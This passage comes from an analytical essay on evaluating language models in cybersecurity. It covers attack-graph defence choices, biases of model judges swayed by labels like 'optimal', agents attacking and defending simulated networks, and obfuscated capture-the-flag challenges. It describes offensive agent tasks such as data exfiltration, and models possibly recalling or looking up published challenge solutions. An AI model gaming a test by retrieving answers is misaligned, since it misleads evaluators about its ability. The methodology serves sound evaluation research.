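MFA is better known and stronger than the record cap, but it makes no difference here because the attacker can go through the web server instead. The record cap is better only because the formula assumes that the attacker always takes the best path. If attackers chose between the two paths at random, either control would leave an average success rate of 0.6. The prompt therefore has to state that the attacker takes the best path, because otherwise recommending MFA would be defensible.

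A program can score any portfolio this way without a judge. *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Malacaria and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does this and also finds the best portfolio for each budget. In its small example, the defender chooses two of four controls. The best pair leaves a risk of 0.2, while another pair that also includes the strongest control leaves a risk of 1.

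### Seven graphs and eight portfolios

Malacaria and Zhang based their graphs on documented types of attack.

| Scenario | States | Steps | Paths | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into an industrial plant | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Ransomware | 7 | 7 | 2 | 37 |
| Industrial plant, extended version | 15 | 18 | 12 | 16 |
| Compromised software supplier | 14 | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| Abuse of cloud services | 15 | 17 | 6 | 11 |
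| Theft of payment cards from a retailer | 20 | 23 | 12 | 13 |
| Compromise of a Kubernetes system, which runs software in containers | 30 | 38 | 44 | 17 |

The smallest graph had three budget levels and the others had four, for a total of 27 combinations of graph and budget. For each combination, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose a portfolio, and a conventional solver computed the optimal one. Malacaria and Zhang added three more for comparison. The *greedy* portfolio contains the controls with the best effectiveness ratings, regardless of the graph. The *coverage* portfolio contains the controls that apply to the most steps, regardless of their ratings. The *poor* portfolio uses at least 80% of the budget but is designed to leave a high risk.

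A panel of four models (ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.1) then judged all eight portfolios under neutral labels such as "defender_A". Ratings ran from "very bad" (1 point) to "excellent" (6 points), and each type of portfolio received 108 ratings.

The prompt gave the strength of each control only as letters. H/M, for example, meant high effectiveness with medium confidence in that estimate. The solver instead used numbers, from 0.1 for H/H to 0.9 for L/L. Under these numbers, two M/M controls on the same step multiply the step's chance of success by 0.25, which is better than a single H/L control at 0.3, but nobody could work this out from the letters. Malacaria and Zhang argue that the mismatch makes their test conservative, since a model can't match the optimum just by optimising the same numbers. That is fair when a model comes close to the optimum, but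 a model that misses it may only have interpreted the letters differently.

The judges had the same problem, because their instructions told them to rate each portfolio by its worst remaining path but the prompt didn't include the numbers needed to calculate it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) warns that a model judge can agree with a human evaluator even when the marking instructions don't determine a winner, because the model applies its own unstated weighting of the criteria. In a security test, that weighting could easily come from the model's stored knowledge.

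### What the models chose and how the panel rated it

The four models' portfolios were close to optimal under the risk formula on the first four graphs, but clearly short of optimal on the other three. The panel also gave the optimal portfolio the highest average rating, 4.82. The models' portfolios averaged between 4.29 and 4.63, the coverage portfolio 3.91, the greedy portfolio 3.55 and the poor portfolio 1.76. These results all come from the standard version of the task, so they can't separate use of the graph from prior knowledge.

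The panel's ratings followed the formula less closely as the graphs grew. The correlation between rating and risk was −0.87 on the smallest graph and −0.27 on the largest, where −1 would mean perfect agreement because a lower risk is better. Malacaria and Zhang attribute the decline to complexity. Some of it may come from pooling the budgets, because the judges compared portfolios only within one budget. A mediocre portfolio with a generous budget can have a lower risk than the best one with a tight budget and still deserve a worse rating. (The p-values printed beside these correlations don't fit the stated sample sizes, so I would ignore them.)

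Claude's portfolios had the lowest risk of any model's according to the formula, but the panel of judges gave them the lowest ratings of the four. On the cloud, retail and Kubernetes graphs, they ranked an average of 2.19 places worse by rating than by risk, compared with 0.11 places on the other four graphs. Claude had chosen controls that had weak individual ratings but worked well together, which the judges apparently failed to notice.

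### Rebuilding the graph from memory

In a separate experiment, which resembles a no-rules run, Malacaria and Zhang hid the graph's links and asked the models to reconstruct the graph. The same four models then rated each reconstruction out of 10 for how faithful it was to the original.

| Information given, besides the graph's size | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Scenario name and description, control names, costs | 7.57 |
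| The same without costs | 7.53 |
| Scenario name and control names | 7.26 |
| Control names only | 6.03 |

The models can evidently use prior knowledge of such attacks to infer much of the sequence from a list of familiar controls. An evaluator who withholds the graph but keeps the familiar names therefore still gives the models some of the graph's information.

It is harder to tell how much the models know, because every prompt gave the exact number of states and steps. The software supplier graph has only one path, with 14 states and 13 steps. A straight line through 14 states also has 13 steps, so a model could have drawn the right shape without knowing anything about software suppliers.

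The scores also lack a baseline, because nobody knows how the judges would have scored a competent attack graph for a different scenario. Without that figure, 6.03 could be either impressive or close to the minimum. The judges also rated the realism of the attack paths, which still scored 8.54 when the models had only the control names, but a graph can be realistic without resembling the original. The judges could provide the baseline by comparing each original with a reconstruction of a different scenario. A program could also compare the links directly once someone had matched up the states.

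### Anonymous controls

Malacaria and Zhang then replaced the control names with labels such as control_1 and had the panel rate the portfolios again, first with the graph and then without it.

| Portfolio | Familiar names, graph | Anonymous controls, graph | Anonymous controls, no graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 4.82 | 4.77 | 4.31 |
| Gemini | 4.63 | 4.57 | 4.32 |
| Grok | 4.56 | 4.54 | 3.89 |
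| ChatGPT | 4.51 | 4.83 | 4.05 |
| Claude | 4.29 | 4.48 | 4.02 |
| Coverage | 3.91 | 3.86 | 2.93 |
| Greedy | 3.55 | 3.77 | 5.42 |
| Poor | 1.76 | 1.82 | 2.36 |

They conclude that the models rely on the structure of the attack rather than on familiar labels. The judges' ratings are reasonable evidence for this, because anonymising the controls reduced the optimal portfolio's rating by only 0.05 points and its lead over the greedy portfolio from 1.27 points to 1.00.

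But the conclusion doesn't extend to choosing defences. Malacaria and Zhang describe changing the names in the evaluation prompts, but not asking the models to choose new portfolios under the anonymous names. The panel was therefore presumably rating portfolios that the models had chosen when they could still see names like "MFA". If a model had chosen MFA purely because of its reputation, its portfolio would now list control_4 instead, and a judge who followed the graph would give it the same rating as before. The 0.05 points measure how much the names affected the judging, not the knowledge advantage of a model choosing defences.

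The renaming was incomplete even for a test of judging. The states and steps kept familiar names, so a strong control on a step called something like "log in with stolen credentials" is easy to recognise as MFA. Malacaria and Zhang don't report any check for such recognition.

The greedy portfolio rose to 5.42 when the judges could not see the graph or the control names. They had little to go on except ratings and costs, and the greedy portfolio contains the best-rated controls by design, so any careful person would probably have preferred it too. The rise still shows that the judges were using the graph when they had it.

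The study did not test familiar names without a graph, so it cannot show how far familiar names make up for a missing graph. The reconstructions suggest that judges in that condition might have inferred plausible attack paths from the names and rated the greedy portfolio lower.

### What the judges add

A judge's stored knowledge can also affect the results, even if the model that chose the portfolio didn't use any. In one variant of the study, the judges gave numerical scores, and their instructions didn't mention reducing risk. On the retail graph, they consistently ranked Gemini's portfolio highest. This portfolio prioritised point-to-point encryption, which protects card data on its way from the card reader to the payment processor. Such encryption is widely recommended against card theft, but it didn't cover the paths in this graph especially well. The judges appear to have rewarded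 its reputation. The anomaly disappeared when they used verbal categories instead of numbers. Someone who saw only the numerical scores might have concluded that Gemini had analysed the graph very well.

Language models acting as judges can ignore even an explicit answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in several quizzes with wrong ones and asked models to mark responses strictly against the supplied answers (*Judging Against the Reference*). With random replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Firmer instructions reduced this loss from 48.7 percentage points to 34.1, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2.

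GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions, so newer judges may be much more reliable when they have an answer to compare with. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the problem may be worse with GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model on Malacaria and Zhang's panel, because conflicting text in the prompt misleads that model on tasks that require stored knowledge. That looks more like trusting the prompt too much than ignoring an answer key. In any case, the attack-graph judges had no answer key, which left much more room for their own opinions.

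Labels also influenced the judges. When Malacaria and Zhang called the poor portfolio "optimal defender", its average rating rose 1.68 points, from 1.76 to 3.44. The same label raised the truly optimal portfolio's rating by 0.98 points, and calling that portfolio "poor" lowered it by 0.44. With the numerical prompt, the mislabelled poor portfolio outscored the optimal one in 71% of cases, compared with 26% under the main prompt. The optimal portfolio's score in these comparisons came from an earlier run under a neutral label, so the judges weren't choosing between the two labels side by side.

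Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a similar effect when ten models rated selections of story elements on a seven-point scale. Labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another language model's raised its average rating by 0.29 to 0.57 points, regardless of who had made it. Malacaria and Zhang found no consistent effect when they swapped the model names on the portfolios. ChatGPT rated portfolios bearing its own name 0.33 points higher than before, but Gemini rated them 0.26 points lower.

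These label effects have little to do with knowledge of security, but they matter here because a judge so easily influenced by the word "optimal" could also be influenced by "encryption".

### Malacaria and Zhang's replies

In response to objections to their method, Malacaria and Zhang say that their main results compare ratings of the same portfolio under different conditions, so the ratings don't need to be correct in absolute terms. They also point out that human experts often disagree about the best portfolio, and say they inspected the odd cases by hand. They present the formula as a controlled reference, not as the truth about real networks, and cite earlier work in which replacing the single numbers with ranges hardly changed the results.

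The reply about comparisons works well for the labels. A gain of 1.68 points for an unchanged portfolio is a real effect on the judges, even if their ratings are inaccurate. The reply doesn't help with the reconstruction scores, which are absolute, or with the claim that models choose defences without relying on names. Experts' disagreement is a good reason not to treat anyone's opinion as the correct answer, but scoring a portfolio against a stated formula doesn't require opinions. Malacaria and Zhang had already calculated the risk of every portfolio in the main study.

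### The missing conditions

The obvious next step is to have the models choose new portfolios under each set of names and score those portfolios with the formula. Malacaria and Zhang asked for all of a graph's budgets in a single prompt, so one condition would take only 28 prompts for four models and seven graphs.

| Condition | Control names | Step and scenario names | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | familiar | familiar | given |
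| Controls renamed | nonsense | familiar | given |
| Everything renamed | nonsense | nonsense | given |
| Graph withheld | familiar | familiar | withheld |
| Floor | nonsense | nonsense | withheld |
| Conflicting | familiar, but shuffled | nonsense | given |

Every prompt should give each control's numerical strength and state that the worst path decides the score. Otherwise, the models would have to guess how the score is calculated. The greedy portfolio's risk is a better baseline than random guessing, because a model can still choose controls by strength and cost.

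In the conflicting condition, the evaluator shuffles the familiar control names but leaves every control's strength, cost and position unchanged, so "MFA" might refer to a weak control on a side path. The optimisation problem is the same as in the fully renamed condition, so any extra risk comes from the misleading names. Familiar step names would create absurd combinations here, such as backups that prevent phishing, which a model might treat as mistakes. The prompt should also say that the names have no special meaning in this exercise.

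*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) used a similar approach for classic optimisation puzzles. They wrote each puzzle in textbook language, as an everyday problem and with its rule inverted, then compared models' answers with an exact solver's. They also adjusted the inverted puzzles to keep them as difficult as the originals. In one set of puzzles similar to map colouring, DeepSeek-R1, now an old model, solved all the textbook versions and about 97% of the everyday ones, but only 38% of the inverted ones. They built a second set from puzzles that a simple greedy method couldn't solve. An attack-graph test needs the same filter, because a model can ignore the graph and still get full marks if the greedy portfolio is optimal.

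Risks on different graphs can differ by orders of magnitude, so averaging them directly would let a few graphs dominate. With $s^*$ as the optimal portfolio, a more even score is

$$Q(s)=\frac{\ln R(s)}{\ln R(s^*)}$$

The score is 0 if the portfolio leaves any path fully open and 1 if the portfolio is optimal. A portfolio with a risk of 0.04 scores 0.70 when the optimal risk is 0.01. The evaluator should drop items where even the optimal portfolio leaves a risk of 1, and should separately count portfolios that exceed the budget.

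Seven graphs are too few for firm conclusions, and results for different budgets on the same graph aren't independent. Malacaria and Zhang also generated 36 random graphs with 10 to 90 states to test solvers that the models had written. Every solver that finished in time found the lowest possible risk. An evaluator could get more test cases by adding names to graphs like these. Names don't affect a solver, though, so the evaluator should either forbid code or report runs that use it separately.

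The items should also distinguish a preference for famous controls from a preference for strong ones. MFA is both in the two-path example, so the evaluator could add an obscure request filter that multiplies the web server step's chance of success by 0.1. With a budget of one, a model that chooses the most famous control picks MFA, one that chooses the strongest picks the filter, and one that reasons about the attack paths picks the record cap. With a budget of two, MFA and the filter together reduce the risk to 0.2, while any pair that includes the record cap leaves it at 0.6. A model that has only learned to protect the shared step would therefore get the first question right and the second wrong.

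## Testing agents that act in simulated networks

In a simulated network, the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again, sometimes for hundreds of steps, whereas an attack-graph question ends once the model has chosen its controls. The comparisons between familiar, renamed and changed versions still work, but the evaluator also has to account for what the model learns during the run.

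### Feedback as a third source

Feedback from the environment is a third source of information, besides stored knowledge and prompt rules. The evaluator can hide error messages that reveal rules, but the agent still has to see what its actions do to the network. In a no-rules run of the defence game, the agent can isolate a host, see the infection stop spreading, and learn what *isolate* does. In the changed-rule version, an agent that ignored the new rule for *isolate* will see the infection spread and can switch to *restore*. It can then score well over the whole game because it learned from its mistake rather than because it followed the prompt.

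Long games also change the size of any difference between conditions. Errors add up over the steps, as they did over CSEBenchmark's 20 runs. An agent that can't recover from a mistake completes 36% of 20-step tasks if it chooses correctly 95% of the time, and 54% if it does so 97% of the time. If familiar names account for those 2 points per choice, they raise the success rate by 18 points, so a knowledge advantage measured in a long game isn't comparable with one measured on single questions. Where agents can recover from mistakes, a generous step limit removes the difference because nearly every agent eventually succeeds.

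The agent also has more opportunities to use prior knowledge, because it keeps discovering new hosts and services. A host called "db-backup" is an obvious place to look for data, and the model may associate a version number with a published vulnerability. All these hints remain if the evaluator removes the rules or renames only the actions.

### What the prompts state

*Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues, 2024) introduced NetSecGame, a simulated company network in which an attacker has to find certain data and send it to an outside server. The prompt contains the environment's rules, everything the agent has discovered so far, an example of each of the five action types, and a list of recent actions. The simulator never sends a list of valid actions, so the model has to fill in the hosts and services itself. Prior knowledge can help the model choose targets and order its actions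 sensibly, but names such as *ScanNetwork* and *ExfiltrateData* already suggest which action comes early and which comes last.

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt for the CybORG defence challenges that defines the actions, shows example replies and gives the model the role of a security expert. The prompt omits the scoring, any strategy, and the fact that the network is simulated. In what was in effect a small no-rules run, the researchers left the *Remove* action undefined, and the model made the plausible but wrong assumption that it disconnected the host. In CybORG, *Remove* deletes malicious processes.

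Tholl and colleagues also explained the rules of CybORG in their 2026 prompt, but left out the attacker's methods and the simulator's hidden information because a human defender wouldn't have them. *Ask the Expert* also uses CybORG, but its language model only advises another agent during training, so the results don't measure how well a language model plays.

*DefenderBench* turns CyberBattleSim, an attack simulator from Microsoft, into a text game. The prompt states the goal (to take over every machine in as few steps as possible) and the format of three action types. Every turn, the model also sees all its earlier actions and their results. It has to use those results, the description of the network and whatever it already knows to work out which attacks succeed on which machines.

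### What the baselines show

Rigaki and colleagues compared their agents with a random player, a random player that never repeats an action, eight human experts, and an agent that learned by trial and error over 50,000 games. In the smaller network, without a defender, their best GPT-4 agent won all its games with a limit of 60 steps and 80% with a limit of 30. With the 60-step limit, it took about 17 steps on average, roughly as many as the human experts. The random player that avoided repeats also won when it had enough steps, so a win is weak evidence of skill unless the limit is tight.

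The trial-and-error agent is a useful comparison because it has no prior knowledge, reads no rules and learns only from feedback. GPT-4 played well without such practice, so it must have relied on its training, the prompt or what it learned within a single game, but the baselines can't show how much each contributed.

The results also depend on the software around the model. GPT-3.5 won no games with a simple prompt because it kept repeating actions, but won a third of them when the software asked it to describe the situation before choosing an action. A different fix, which made the model's replies more random whenever it repeated itself, raised GPT-3.5 to 27%, but GPT-4 scored 43% with it instead of 100%. The evaluator therefore needs to keep the agent software the same in every condition.

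Prompts can also contain false but useful statements. In a separate test on CyberBattleSim, the agent kept stopping before it had found the last of ten machines, so the researchers told it that the network had more than 20. An evaluator would be wrong to credit the resulting persistence to security knowledge.

Lukáš, Shin and colleagues used NetSecGame to test how changing a network's addresses affects attacking agents (*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, 2026). They trained several kinds of attacker on five versions of one network that differed only in their addresses, then tested them on a sixth. Agents that depended on particular addresses did much worse on the new version. Agents built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded most often there.

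The sixth version, with its new addresses, is a good test of whether the conventional agents had memorised the training networks. But the simpler of the two language-model agents wasn't trained on any of the six versions, so the sixth was no newer to it than the others. The ports, services and action names also stayed the same, so the result doesn't show how much the model relied on knowledge of security.

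The addresses may still have affected the agent's performance. While collecting example games, the researchers recorded 142 wins on the version whose addresses began with 192.168.1 and 199 on the version whose addresses began with 172.19.0. If both versions had the same number of attempts, the difference is large, and it is surprising that the agent won less often with 192.168.1, which is one of the most familiar address ranges.

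Castro and colleagues compared a team of GPT-4o-mini defenders with no defence and with a team trained by reinforcement learning. The score is a sum of penalties, so closer to zero is better. The reinforcement learning team averaged −493 and the GPT-4o-mini team −2,547. Against one type of attacker, the GPT-4o-mini team did worse than no defence.

That doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini knows little about defending networks, because the trained team had practised under the scoring rule, which penalises interruptions to service, and the language models had never been given it. The prompt also left out *Monitor* and *Sleep*, two of the actions a trained agent used most in a game the researchers examined. It explained that *Restore* disrupts users, which may be why a language model in a similar game avoided that action. Some of the models' choices probably reflect the prompt more than any prior belief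 about good defence.

The choice of prompt may have mattered as well. In earlier trials with one language-model defender, adding a role and examples to the bare instructions improved o1-mini's score from −3,890.5 to −3,022 but worsened GPT-4o-mini's from −2,888 to −3,810. Castro and colleagues used the longer prompt for all later experiments, so the GPT-4o-mini team played with the version on which that model had done worst. (With two games per experiment, some of this could be chance.)

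*DefenderBench* ran each model five times on two networks: a chain network, whose machines form a regular pattern, and a less regular one. The first two columns below show the percentage of machines each model took over, and the third shows its score on a multiple-choice quiz about threats. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Player | Chain network | Irregular network | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
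| Random choice | 19.4 | 22.2 | 25.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8.3 | 16.7 | 71.0 |
| o1-preview | 16.7 | 16.6 | 77.4 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 20.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 33.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 74.2 |

The chain has 12 machines, so Phi's 8.3% means it never got past its starting machine. Phi and o1-preview both did well on the quiz but worse than a random player on the networks. The random player had an advantage because it picked from a list of actions, while the models had to write theirs out correctly. Without a count of invalid actions, nobody can tell whether o1-preview misjudged the network or wrote commands the simulator rejected.

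Llama and o3 did far better on the chain than on the irregular network, although the instructions were the same. An agent that has worked out how to take over the first few machines in a chain can repeat the pattern, and the prompt includes every earlier success. So part of the difference may be due to learning from feedback, but the irregular network is probably harder in other ways too.

Asking the models to think step by step also had large effects. GPT-4o's average over the two networks rose from 56.3% to 73.3%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 61.1% to 44.5%. The added sentence contained no information about security or the rules, so a low score without it is weak evidence that a model lacked information about either.

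### One challenge in 24 forms

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player exploits a deliberate weakness in a program to recover a secret text called the flag. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites Python challenges without changing what the programs do. The versions of a challenge form a family, and the same strategy solves all of them.

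The tool can replace the names of variables, functions and classes with programming terms or random strings from various languages. It can also insert loops that never run, if-statements whose conditions are always false, functions that do nothing useful, and irrelevant comments, separately or all together. The false conditions can be complicated enough that it takes work to see they are false. Some of the inserted code reuses names from the original program, which makes it look relevant. The tool can also pass the program through PyObfuscator, which renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the code.

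After each rewrite, Evolve-CTF runs the challenge's reference solution to confirm that it still recovers the flag. Honarvar and colleagues dropped several challenges because they couldn't confirm this or because the program contained deliberate syntax errors. The check also revealed a bug in one benchmark's solution. Passing the check shows that the rewritten challenge is solvable, but not that it is as easy as the original.

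The study took challenges from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, and kept those that strong models of the time could already solve, since making an unsolvable challenge harder reveals nothing. This left 16 families, only two of them from Cybench. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were tested in 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per run. Each percentage below is the share of 1,040 attempts that succeeded.

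| Inserted code | Original names | Renamed | Original names, then obfuscated | Renamed, then obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 97.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Comments | 97.0 | 96.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| If-statements | 95.1 | 91.0 | 22.9 | 24.5 |
| Functions | 94.3 | 89.4 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| Loops | 88.5 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 25.1 |
| All four | 64.0 | 55.7 | 24.7 | 24.2 |

Renaming alone lowered the success rate by 0.7 points, and Honarvar and colleagues conclude that models are highly robust to it. That is right for the original programs, but renaming lowers success more as the code gets harder to read, by 4.9 points with inserted functions, 7.3 with loops and 8.3 with all four additions. With a success rate of 98% on the original programs, the models may have had enough spare ability that losing the names hardly mattered. The original names may also help a model tell the real code from the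 padding, in which case the drop in success has little to do with what the names mean.

When tested separately, the four additions produced drops that sum to 17.1 points, but together they lowered scores by 34.0 points, even though the tool limits how much code it inserts. Models ran nearly twice as many commands on these versions as on the originals (8,776 against 4,440). Most of the extra commands searched the file or printed small parts of it.

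Obfuscation had by far the largest effect, and the table understates it. In three of the 16 families, running the supplied program is enough to get the flag, so the models succeeded even when the code was obfuscated. If the models scored perfectly on those three, the 28.4% average under obfuscation alone drops to about 12% for the other 13.

The models ran out of tokens in 97.9% of failed attempts and submitted three wrong flags in 1.1%. In one case, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the code was compressed but made a syntax error in its script for unpacking it, and had used much of its token budget by the time it fixed the script. As with the disguised planning tasks, a higher token limit would probably raise some of the scores, so the evaluator should report success at several limits.

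Evolve-CTF tests how much a model depends on the surface form of a program. It doesn't test whether the model can use new rules, because the weakness and the way to exploit it stay the same. For example, one of the Cybench challenges uses a cipher that shifts each letter by its position in the message. In all 24 versions, the player has to shift the letters back by the same amounts, so a model that already knows the cipher can use that knowledge every time.

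The renaming also did not change the names of library functions. In one renamed and padded program, DeepSeek found the important lines by searching for standard functions that convert between text and numbers. A changed-rule version would alter the cipher itself, for example by shifting each letter by the square of its position. Recalling the usual method would then produce gibberish, but a model could still find the flag by reading the code.

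### Published solutions

Many capture-the-flag challenges come from public competitions, and players often post their solutions online, where they can enter a model's training data. Honarvar and colleagues name this risk and point to similar effects on mathematics tests, but they don't measure how much it raises capture-the-flag scores. A 98% success rate on the original challenges could therefore reflect either ability or exposure to the solutions in training. Keeping only the challenges that earlier models could solve may also have favoured challenges with well-known solutions.

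The results are evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation, in which a model remembers the flag itself. Rewriting the program presumably leaves the flag unchanged, so a model that remembered it could have submitted it without reading any code, but the models seldom solved the obfuscated versions outside the three easy families. It is much harder to rule out that they remembered the method, because the same method works across a whole family.

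An evaluator can test for both. If the evaluator replaces the flag before every run, a model that submits the published flag has almost certainly recalled it or looked it up. Giving the model only the challenge's title and description shows whether it can name the flag or describe the solution from memory. Changing one step of the solution, as with the squared shift, tests for a remembered method. If the agent has web access, the evaluator should also search its logs for visits to published solutions, because the score is the same whether the model remembered the answer or found it during the test.

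### Putting a translation layer in between

An evaluator can't rename actions or change their effects in a fixed simulator by editing the prompt alone, because the simulator still uses the old names and behaves in the old way. A *translation layer* solves this problem with a small program that rewrites everything passing between the model and the simulator.

One of the agents that Lukáš and colleagues tested already works like this. Its software replaces a host's address with a description such as "host0-port22/TCP", lets the agent choose an action in those terms, and translates the choice back into a real command. They point out that any agent could use the same wrapper. Their aim was to give the agent more meaningful names, but an evaluator can also use the wrapper to substitute meaningless ones.

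Let $m$ be the renaming and $o$ what the simulator reports. The model sees $m(o)$ and replies with an action $a$, and the simulator executes

$$\sigma\big(m^{-1}(a)\big)$$

Here $m^{-1}$ restores the real name, and $\sigma$ is an optional swap of two actions. If $\sigma$ exchanges *isolate* and *restore*, the layer produces four versions of the defence game without any change to the simulator:

| Version | The model sends | The simulator executes |
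|---|---|---|
| Standard | isolate | isolate |
| Renamed | brell | isolate |
| Changed-rule | isolate | restore |
| Neutral | brell | restore |

When action names are swapped, the prompt must describe what each action does in that version, and the simulator's feedback must match. If the model sends *isolate* and the simulator returns "restore in progress", the layer between the model and the simulator must rename the action in that message, or the test will accidentally reveal the swap. The same applies to error messages, logs and any field that repeats the last action. An action's duration and the rules for when it is allowed should move with its effect.

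The evaluator can check the layer by running a scripted player twice with the same random seed, once without the layer and once through it with the correct translation. Both runs should go through identical states and end with the same score. This check serves the same purpose as the reference solution in Evolve-CTF, and also shows that the best possible result is the same in all four versions.

Some agent software needs adjusting before it can fairly compare familiar action names with invented ones. When Tholl and colleagues' program can't find the name of an action in the model's reply, it picks the action closest in meaning. That works for "quarantine the server" but not for a misspelling of an invented name such as *brell*, so it would favour the familiar version over the renamed one. The evaluator should require exact names in every version.

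The layer is practical for simulators with a fixed list of actions. An agent with an ordinary command line can run any command and read any file, so some of the output will almost always contain a real name. In that case it is easier to rewrite the challenge itself, as Honarvar and colleagues did.

### Separating invalid actions from poor ones

Simulators differ in how they treat invalid actions, which can distort comparisons. In Castro and colleagues' software, a reply that the program can't read counts as *Sleep* for that turn. The trained agents often chose to sleep, so doing nothing is sometimes a reasonable move in this game, and an unreadable reply may score better than a readable but poor one. In Lukáš and colleagues' setup, NetSecGame deducts 10 points for a failed action on top of the usual 1 point per step.

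The log should therefore record, for every turn, which of these happened:

- The program couldn't read the reply.
- The action or its target doesn't exist.
- The action exists but wasn't allowed at that point.
- The action was allowed but changed nothing, like scanning the same network twice.
- The action changed something.

Only the last two reflect the model's judgment of the network. Lukáš and colleagues report that language-model agents sometimes repeated invalid actions in a loop, and a single loop can add dozens of entries to the log. Reporting the share of games with a loop, as well as the share of invalid actions, keeps a few games with long loops from dominating the result.

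To measure the effect of invalid actions, the evaluator can run the test again and let the model retry an invalid action up to three times without losing a turn. The error message should be the same each time and give no reason. Suppose an agent wins 62% of games with familiar names and 48% with nonsense names, and retries raise these figures to 63% and 57%. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 6, so more than half of the apparent advantage from prior knowledge came from the agent's trouble writing the strange names or keeping track of what was allowed.

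### Comparing first steps with later ones

To score an agent's first action, which comes before any feedback, the evaluator can let a scripted player finish the game. If $V(s,a)$ is the average final score when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the script plays on from there, the loss from a choice is

$$\ell(s,a)=\max_{a'}V(s,a')-V(s,a)$$

A loss of zero means no other action would have led to a better result. Comparing the average first-step loss with and without the rules shows how much the rules help before the agent gets any feedback. Each game has only one first step, so the evaluator needs many different starting situations rather than many steps in a few of them.

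An agent may improve during a game because later situations are easier, not because it learned from feedback. To check, the evaluator can stop the game at, say, step 10 and give the same situation to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the earlier actions and results. NetSecGame suits this test because each report lists everything the agent has discovered, so the fresh copy gets the same facts about the network.

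Suppose that, without the rules, an agent picks a best action in 30% of first steps and 65% of tenth steps, while a fresh copy that hasn't seen the earlier moves does so in 35% of those tenth steps. The later situations are slightly easier, which accounts for 5 points of the 35-point increase. The other 30 come from having seen the earlier moves. Some of those 30 points could come from the agent copying its past actions, whether or not they worked, rather than learning from their results. Showing another fresh copy the earlier actions without their results would separate the two effects.

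Castro and colleagues' agents had almost no chance to learn within the game. At each step they received the standing instructions and the current report, which included only the last action and whether it had succeeded. *DefenderBench* shows agents the whole history, so a good late-game score could come from learning within the game. In their set-up, such a score would have to come mostly from the prompt and stored knowledge.

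### Random and scripted players

An agent's score is hard to read without players whose information is known exactly. The evaluator should run at least five of them through the same translation layer:

| Player | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | Whether acting helps at all |
| Picks valid actions at random | The score without knowledge, rules or learning |
| Picks at random without repeating | How far mere persistence goes |
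| Follows ordinary practice | What recall alone would achieve |
| Follows the stated rules | What a careful reader could achieve |

The test should use two kinds of random player, one that picks only from the valid actions and one that picks from all the actions a model could write. A model that beats only the second may have learned little more than which actions the simulator accepts.

The last two players matter most in the changed-rule version. If *isolate* now starts a three-turn reinstall, a script that isolates every infected host should do badly, while one that follows the new rules should do as well as before. If the two scripts get similar scores, the network penalizes mistakes too little to show whether a model read the rules, and the evaluator should choose harder starting situations.

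Even where the scripts differ, the final score doesn't show why a model did badly. Suppose the ordinary-practice script scores 31, the rule-following script 88 and the model 35. The model may have ignored the rules, or it may have followed them and made unrelated mistakes. To find out, the evaluator can take only the turns where the two scripts would choose different actions and count how often the model agreed with each. If it agreed with the ordinary-practice script on 70% of those turns and the rule-following script on 10%, it was mostly relying on prior knowledge. If this pattern appears only in the first few turns, the model learned the new rule from the network after failing to take it from the prompt.

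## Computing the contributions and reading the pattern

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 400 scenarios of the defence game in all four conditions of the two-by-two design, with these made-up scores:

| | Rules given | Rules withheld | Rule benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Nonsense names | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge advantage | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.08 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction.

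The model's score of 0.25 is higher than the 0.20 expected from guessing among five actions. The *standard error* of a score is roughly how far it typically falls from the score the evaluator would get with unlimited scenarios. For a guesser it is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/400}=0.02$, so 95% of guessers would score between about 0.16 and 0.24. Because 0.25 is just outside that range, the evaluator should look for a small leak before interpreting the other scores to the nearest percentage point.

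### Why the interaction changes sign

The rules add 8 points less when the names are familiar, but this doesn't establish that stored knowledge and rules partly replace each other, because the model had less room to improve. It already scored 0.55 with familiar names and no rules, so the rules could add at most 0.45. Measured by the share of errors removed, the rules worked better with familiar names. They cut the error rate by 82% (from 0.45 to 0.08), compared with 60% for nonsense names (from 0.75 to 0.30).

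Statisticians often compare such scores as *log-odds*. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The four scores become 2.44, 0.20, 0.85 and −1.10. The interaction is then

$$(2.44-0.20)-(0.85+1.10)\approx+0.30$$

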